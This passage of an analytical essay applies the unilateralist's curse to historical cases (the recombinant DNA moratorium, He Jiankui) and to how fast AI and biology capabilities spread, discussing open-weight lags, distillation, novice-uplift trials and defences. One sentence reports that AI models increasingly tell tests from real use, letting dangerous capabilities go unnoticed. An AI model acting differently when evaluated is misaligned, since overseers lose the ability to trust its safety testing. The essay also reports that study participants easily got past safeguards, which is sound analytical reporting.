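George had tried before. Discover's *Rogue Geoengineer Illegally Dumped Tons of Iron Into the Pacific in July* recounts that he planned in 2007 to fertilise waters near the Galápagos and Canary Islands, but his business failed and Spain and Portugal banned his boats from their ports. Governments helped to stop him that time, but he was still able to find another sponsor and another ocean, much as the balloon company Make Sunsets later moved from Mexico to the United States.

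Critics worried that blooms would use up other nutrients, reduce oxygen in the water or favour toxic plankton. According to The Conversation's *Mixing iron into the North Pacific stirs geo-engineering controversy*, no experiment until then had produced these effects, except possibly the loss of nutrients. The 2012 project caused no known lasting damage, and in 2013 parties to the main treaty on marine dumping adopted an amendment to regulate such work. The project is a good example of someone acting against expert opinion, but because harm remains unproven, it does not illustrate a harmful misjudgement well.

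### He Jiankui's gene-edited babies

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls from embryos whose genes he had altered to try to make them resistant to HIV. A third gene-edited child was born later. Many laboratories could have done the same by working with a fertility clinic. Several had already edited human embryos for research but chose not to start a pregnancy, because they considered it unsafe, unethical or illegal.

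He was far from the most skilled of them. Specialists who saw his data criticised the quality of the editing and said there were established ways to protect the children from infection. More than a hundred Chinese scientists signed a statement condemning the work. He said he wanted to help families affected by HIV, and may have believed it, but the Chinese court that sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019 found that he had sought fame and profit.

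Hundreds of people had the basic skills for other reasons, but only someone who favoured the final step would recruit couples and a clinic for it, so selection into ability happened at the last stage. A few American scientists had heard of his plans, and some urged him not to go ahead, but none raised the alarm in public before the announcement. Any one of them might have stopped him by doing so. When one person is enough, someone tends to act too readily, but here nobody exposed a colleague, perhaps because each scientist had only part of the story or thought it was someone else's responsibility.

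The gene-edited children bear the risk of He Jiankui's mistakes, and little information about their health is public. In the short term, his experiment mostly discouraged other researchers. The Russian biologist Denis Rebrikov said in 2019 that he hoped to produce gene-edited babies too, but he has announced no births. He Jiankui was therefore not the only person willing to do it, but he was the first who also had a clinic and weak supervision.

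### The recombinant DNA moratorium

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms, and some worried that the resulting microbes might spread disease. In July 1974 a group led by Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, asked scientists worldwide to put off certain experiments until they could discuss the dangers. Bostrom and colleagues report that the moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

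The methods were so new that only a few laboratories could have done these experiments. Berg's was one of them, and he had already postponed an experiment of his own after colleagues raised concerns. The most able people were among the first to call for restraint, which is the opposite of what we would expect from selection into ability. They had acquired their skills to study genes, not to take the particular step that worried them.

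Few laboratories could act in 1939 either, so small numbers alone cannot explain why the biologists' pause held and Szilard's failed. Berg's appeal came from recognised leaders in the field, whereas Weart thinks the French might have found Szilard's plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. The biologists made their request openly, so everyone could see who had agreed to it. They asked for a pause on only some experiments, and only until a meeting. In 1939, war was about to start, and the crucial result was published while the letters were still in the post.

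The feared microbes never appeared, and regulators later relaxed the guidelines. In hindsight, the biologists may have delayed some harmless research by several months. The moratorium is good evidence that a small group of capable people can restrain itself without threats, but it does not show that this restraint prevented a disaster. It also lasted less than a year, while there were still few capable laboratories.

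### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who could act | Who did | Peers' view | Motive | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbits, 1859 | Many settlers, few with wild rabbits | Austin | Imports were common | Sport | A lasting plague |
| Fission results, 1939 | A few similar groups | Joliot's team | Most of those asked would wait | Open science, energy, credit | Official research in several countries |
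| Recombinant DNA, 1974–75 | A few laboratories | Nobody during the pause | Leaders wanted a pause | Public safety | Guidelines |
| H-bomb article, 1979 | Many insiders, few outsiders | Morland and his magazine | Many scientists opposed | Public debate | No proven harm |
| Iron, 2012 | Anyone with a ship and funds | George and a village company | Scientists condemned it | Salmon and carbon credits | No known lasting harm |
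| Gene-edited babies, 2018 | Many laboratories with clinics | He Jiankui | Scientists condemned it | Helping patients, fame | Three births, prison |

In three of the five cases where somebody acted, other people had better means and held back. In the other two, Joliot's team and Austin were among the most able, although Austin did not know it. These cases only weakly support the idea that strong actors are usually the ones to act, but they are compatible with the model behind it. Publishing an article or emptying dust from a ship takes few steps, which is when Sandberg and Nelson expect weaker actors to matter most. Only states succeeded at long tasks, such as building a hydrogen bomb.

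Carelessness may explain some of the cases, though hindsight makes it easy to see. Austin looks reckless because his rabbits spread, while the dozens of settlers who released tame rabbits look harmless. He Jiankui's secrecy and George's disregard for expert opinion are better evidence of carelessness, because other people could have recognised them before anything went wrong.

No case contains every element of the curse. *The Progressive* had the most clearly altruistic motive, but nobody has shown that its article did harm. The harm was clearest in Australia, where the motive was private and there was little disagreement for a vote to resolve. In 1939 the disagreement was real and the consequences were large, but fear of competitors influenced the decision, and a French refusal to publish might only have delayed a discovery that several groups were about to make.

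### What the record leaves out

People who hold back seldom leave evidence of it. Weart wrote that only Paris and Columbia were looking for the neutrons, but Rotblat found them in Warsaw at about the same time. Weart's count apparently omits him because he kept his idea to himself. His restraint is well known only because he later became famous and talked about it. Bostrom and colleagues think it plausible that other physicists also kept quiet. If so, there were more actors in 1939 than were recorded, and a higher proportion of them were careful.

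Even good records simplify what happened. The official American account of the bomb project, Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, lists Fermi among the physicists who prompted the early efforts to restrict publication and seek government support. A reader would not guess that Fermi had opposed the secrecy from the start.

This bias can be large. Suppose somebody goes ahead in 30% of unilateralist situations, and historians learn of 90% of those cases but only 10% of the cases where everyone holds back. Somebody will then have gone ahead in 79% of the recorded cases. These percentages are invented, but they show how most recorded cases could involve somebody acting even if restraint were common.

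Failed attempts also tend to be forgotten, which makes those who act look more able than they are. If weak actors make 90 attempts and succeed 5% of the time, while strong actors make 10 and succeed 90% of the time, strong actors will account for two thirds of the successes with a tenth of the attempts. George's failure in 2007 drew wide notice largely because he tried again, and historians care about the 90 earlier shipments of rabbits only because of what happened after Austin's.

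People may also be more likely to remember unilateral acts that turned out well, as Bostrom and colleagues suggest of history's dissidents. This would make acting alone look safer than it is. It also looks more common than it is, because cases of quiet restraint are lost from the record. The selection of cases here adds a further bias, since Bostrom and colleagues chose three of them to illustrate the curse. Those three can show that the curse is possible, but not how often it happens.

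Even a random sample of five actors would be too small to estimate frequency well. If three of the five were not among the most able, the 95% confidence interval for the true proportion would run from about 15% to 95%. A single case can still refute an absolute claim. Morland's case refutes the claim that only insiders can reveal a well-kept secret, and Berg's moratorium refutes the claim that scientists never hold back together when any of them could go ahead.

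In most of the six cases, the people who acted did not think they were risking a catastrophe. Joliot's team expected power stations sooner than bombs, and Austin expected game to shoot. History offers little evidence on whether the reluctance that Lewis, Allen and colleagues found in small groups would hold for someone who knew that a mistake could kill millions. The best-documented actors in that position were governments with nuclear weapons, which had to consider their enemies as well as their own doubts.

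## How fast the ability to cause a catastrophe is spreading

Paul Berg's moratorium held while only a few laboratories could do the experiments that worried him. Whether similar restraint could work for newer dangers depends partly on how long only a few actors have the means to cause a catastrophe. The effective number of actors stays low during that time. As the means spread, more actors have an ability close to 1, and the original model of the curse, which assumes everyone is equally able, becomes more accurate. Selection into ability should also weaken as the means get cheaper.

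The most recent evidence comes from AI and biology. As of late 2026, knowledge is spreading quickly in both fields, but there is much weaker evidence that practical laboratory skill is spreading too.

### Reaching a fixed level and staying ahead

Progress in computing can increase the number of capable actors and still leave the leaders ahead. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain this with two effects adapted from *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020). The access effect is that better chips and algorithms make it cheaper each year to train an AI model to a given level of performance, so more actors can do it. The performance effect is that a given training budget also buys more performance each year, so the biggest spenders keep reaching levels that nobody has reached before.

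The access effect can be very large. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. To show how the two effects combine, Pilz and colleagues imagine a large investor, a company with a moderate budget and an individual, none of whom has yet reached a dangerous capability X. As efficiency improves, the large investor reaches X first, then the company, then the individual. By then the large investor is well beyond X.

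Which effect matters more depends on the danger. In a technology race, the capability gap between the contenders matters most, and the performance effect can preserve it. Most other catastrophic steps require only a fixed level of ability, so a virus is just as dangerous even if someone else has a better laboratory.

Toner (2025), in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, similarly distinguishes policies aimed at the frontier from policies aimed at a fixed capability. She thinks a government can track the few organisations that build the largest systems but cannot keep a fixed capability scarce for long without increasingly intrusive controls. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out that nuclear weapons, by contrast, depend on enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck that made non-proliferation at least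 somewhat enforceable. Toner asks readers to imagine that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept falling. Inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large plot of land, since ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

She calls the time between the first clear sign of a dangerous capability and its wide availability an adaptation buffer. During this time, society knows what is coming and can prepare. A buffer gets longer if developers delay the spread of a capability, or if forecasters recognise it earlier.

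### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The developer of an open-weight AI model publishes its parameters, so anyone with suitable hardware can run it, alter it and remove its safeguards. The time these models take to catch up with closed ones roughly measures how long only a few companies control an AI capability.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured this delay on a general index of AI performance by comparing each major open-weight release with the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. By 3 December the delay had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Several earlier flagship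 models were between two and six months behind at launch.

Other measurements give similar or longer delays. The research group Epoch AI found that the delay on its own index has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a delay of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on private ones. Private tests are probably the better guide, since developers can train their models on public questions, deliberately or not.

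Downloading a model is also of limited use to someone who cannot afford the hardware to run it. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. A capability that only a few companies have today could therefore reach other well-funded organisations within a few months and hobbyists within about a year.

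These delays don't include the time that companies keep new models private. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case the leader has had the capability for longer than the figures show. The indexes also measure general performance, and two models that match overall can differ greatly in how well they do something dangerous.

When a developer publishes a model's weights, thousands of people gain access on the same day, much as if a barrier they all faced had fallen. But if many of them also rely on that model for advice about whether a step is safe, they may all make the same mistake, so the effective number of actors would rise by less than the number of downloads.

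### Falling costs, distillation and chips

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score with AI has fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, scoring 75% on a test of PhD-level science cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. The annual rate of decline is 75-fold when a model first reaches a score and slows to 4.7-fold two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower overall estimate of five- to tenfold a year.

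The fall in price matters most for projects that need many AI agents working for a long time. If prices keep falling 13-fold a year, a project that needs $1 million of computing today would need about $77,000 in a year and $5,900 in two, so far more people could afford it. The number of able actors need not rise 13-fold a year, though, because almost anyone could already afford a question that cost 30 cents, and because in biology a lack of money often isn't what stops people.

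Followers can also catch up through distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of accounts to hold millions of exchanges with its model Claude for this purpose, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*. If distillation works well, selling access to a model lets others copy some of its ability, even if the developer keeps the weights secret.

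Observers disagree about how much of the Chinese companies' progress comes from distillation. The Chinese commentator 佘 (2026), in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, argues that Kimi K3.1 Pro is a counterexample to the view that they rely on it, because the model improved on its predecessor after American developers had strengthened their defences. Moonshot, which develops Kimi, attributes the predecessor's success to its own technical innovations. The improvement is reasonable evidence that Moonshot does not depend entirely on distillation, but the defences may not have been fully effective, and Moonshot could have collected useful data before they were in place.

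American controls on chip exports work against a different kind of spread, that of computing capacity to China. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts one Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest data centre, in Tennessee. But Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, mentions trade data suggesting that smugglers moved about $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia.

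Chip controls can therefore limit how many actors build the most advanced systems. They do much less to limit how many use a system that someone else has released. Toner considers the controls useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but a much more realistic way to limit who can assemble the hundreds of thousands that a frontier model may require.

### Whether AI gives novices laboratory skills

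Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested how much AI models help novices do laboratory work. The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, each worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory. They had up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together represent much of the laboratory work of making a virus. Participants were randomly given either the internet without AI (76 people) or the internet plus the leading models of summer 2025 with some of their safeguards turned off (77 people).

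Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). AI seemed to help with parts of the work. The group with AI had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, although none of these differences was statistically significant. Its members also tended to get further before failing. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

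So few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only a 36% chance of detecting it. A very large benefit fits the data less well, since a new calculation from the completion counts gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly −10 to +7 percentage points for AI's effect. For the higher of two epidemic risk estimates, Righetti, one of the trial's senior authors, assumed a gain of 10 points among science and engineering graduates. The models of mid-2025 probably gave a smaller gain than that, at least to beginners with eight weeks to learn.

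The trial made some things easier than they would be for a real attacker, who would have to find a laboratory and materials and combine the separate tasks into one project. It may have made other things harder, because the participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with AI never showed it a picture of their work. The biggest limitation is that developers have released several generations of models since August 2025. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

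Results for tasks done on a computer were very different. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology questions and programming tasks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices who could use AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also beat experts without AI on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.

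The two studies are consistent if AI helps mostly with the informational steps and much less with the physical ones. People who already have laboratory skills might gain more than novices, because they can recognise bad advice and carry out good advice. Most of the biosecurity experts interviewed for Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, published in February 2026, were more worried about sophisticated actors than about novices. The first large increase in actors able to cause a catastrophe may therefore come from trained biologists, a group much smaller than the general public but much larger than state weapons programmes.

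That increase could still be substantial. Righetti estimates that, without further help from AI, about 89,000 people could engineer a virus without the authorities stopping them. That number would rise to about 981,000 if AI passes his thresholds for laboratory and planning help. Both figures are very uncertain, with 90% ranges of 23,000 to 405,000 and 206,000 to 4.9 million. Few of these people would ever want to cause an epidemic. But Righetti's model does not estimate how many might start a dangerous project that they believed was useful, which is the relevant number for honest error.

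### Developers' risk classifications

AI companies have become more cautious about biology since the trial began. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) states that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Transformer reports that OpenAI described GPT-5.2 in December 2025 as "on the cusp" of providing such help. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 under the third level of its safety scale and judged that the fourth was not yet necessary.

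These classifications do not contradict the trial. A company may add safeguards because it cannot rule out a danger, without having shown that the danger exists, and Anthropic said it was unsure how its test results for Opus 4.6 translated into real-world help. The tests are also becoming less reliable. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so a dangerous capability could go unnoticed. The classifications are therefore good evidence that AI's knowledge of biology has improved, but weaker evidence about how many people could now do the work. Repeating the laboratory trial with the models of late 2026 would provide much better evidence about that.

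### Barriers that keep ability unequal

The simplest way to slow the spread of a model's abilities is to withhold its weights. The developer can then monitor how people use the model and ban those who misuse it, whereas nobody can recall published weights. But safeguards on a closed model don't always work. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the safeguards.

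Withholding a model also delays the spread of its abilities for only a limited time. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Axios reports that Anthropic responded by shutting off access for everyone. By early November, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone could download, had passed Fable 5's score on the index that Raschka used. The two models may differ in the specific abilities that worried the government, but five months is still a short time to prepare.

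Developers can also remove dangerous material from a model's training data. David Manheim, founder of the Association for Long Term Existence and Resilience, suggested to Transformer that developers leave out everything about the microbiology of infectious diseases. He expects this to make models less useful for some research but very hard to misuse. The protection would be weaker for an open-weight model, since someone with the missing material could later train the model on it.

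Screening DNA orders is a physical barrier. Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against lists of dangerous sequences and ask customers how they plan to use the DNA. Screening works regardless of which AI model a customer has used, and it makes one of the harder steps even more difficult. According to Transformer, no US law required screening in February 2026. President Trump had rescinded an earlier rule for federally funded research, the deadline for a replacement had passed, and Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar had just introduced a bill to make screening mandatory. As long as screening is voluntary, a customer rejected by one company can try another.

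Screening and user bans are less effective against honest error than against malice. A respected laboratory with a dangerous but well-meant project would probably pass a check on its intentions, and its staff could get approved access to restricted AI tools. These barriers therefore lower the ability of the outsiders they target but leave the ability of established institutions close to 1, so the curse would then operate among those institutions.

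### An example of risk over time

A new example shows how the spread of ability could change P, the chance that at least one actor wrongly takes a harmful step. Suppose a leader gains the ability to take the step at month 0. Four close rivals gain it at month 4, the average delay Epoch AI found for open-weight models. Another 15 actors gain it at month 12, when the technology runs on ordinary hardware, and 80 more at month 24. The numbers of followers are invented. Each actor decides once, on gaining the ability, and their errors are independent.

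The table applies the weighted formula to three cases. In the first, AI alone is enough to take the step, so everyone who reaches the leader's level has an ability of 1, and each has the usual 15.9% chance of misjudgement. In the second, the step also requires practical skill. The leader has this skill, but each follower has only a 10% chance of success. In the third, AI alone is enough but the step is plainly ruinous (V* = −3), so each actor misjudges it only 0.13% of the time.

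| Month | Actors at the leader's level | AI alone is enough | Followers lack practical skill | Plainly ruinous step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 5 | 57.8% | 21.1% | 0.7% |
| 12 | 20 | 96.8% | 37.9% | 2.7% |
| 24 | 100 | almost 100% | 82.7% | 12.6% |

In the first case, the original model becomes accurate within a year, and what happens afterwards hardly matters. In the second, 20 actors have the same AI as the leader at month 12 and 100 have it at month 24, but the effective number of actors is only 2.8 and then 10.2. The evidence suggests that biology is closer to the second case, and some kinds of cyberattack may be closer to the first. Even in the second case, the followers eventually account for most of the risk.

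The delay before followers catch up affects when the risk arrives, but not how large it finally becomes. If every delay in the table doubled, P would take twice as long to reach each value. Delay is valuable mainly because it gives people time to reduce the danger in other ways.

### Whether defences spread fast enough

The main reply to these figures is that defences also improve and spread. The leaders can use their better models to find and fix vulnerabilities before others can exploit them with weaker models, as Pilz and colleagues suggest for cybersecurity. Toner lists other defences that have little to do with AI, including stockpiles of protective equipment, wider disease monitoring, and vaccines that work against many strains of flu. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) likewise argues that governments should do more to adapt, alongside trying to restrict what AI can do. Many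 of these measures work whatever the actor's motive. A vaccine, for example, protects people equally well against an attack and an accident.

Some early evidence supports this view. Stewart links to data in which cyber incidents stayed flat for four months after the release of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, despite warnings about AI's hacking skills. But four months is a short time, and victims may discover or report attacks much later.

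Defenders also have to get their improvements to everyone who needs them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises a test in which an open-weight model used published security fixes for the Firefox browser to create working attacks before users had received the update. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. A published fix can therefore help attackers before it reaches users. Pilz and colleagues think that, in biology, even a superior model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one.

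Suppose, in the example, that AI alone is enough to take the step and that the defences are equally likely to stop any actor, including the leader. To hold P at 15.9% as ability spreads, the defences would have to stop 79% of attempts when there are five able actors, 95% when there are 20 and 98.9% when there are 100. Enough new actors could therefore push P above 15.9% even if the defences stopped 90% of attempts.

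The timing of a defence matters as much as its quality. Suppose a perfect defence takes two years to build. If work starts when the leader first gains the ability, the defence is ready just before the last 80 actors catch up, when P has reached 96.8%. If a clear forecast allows work to start a year earlier, the defence is ready just before month 12, when P is 57.8%. To limit the risk to the leader's own 15.9%, work would have to start 20 months before the leader gained the ability.
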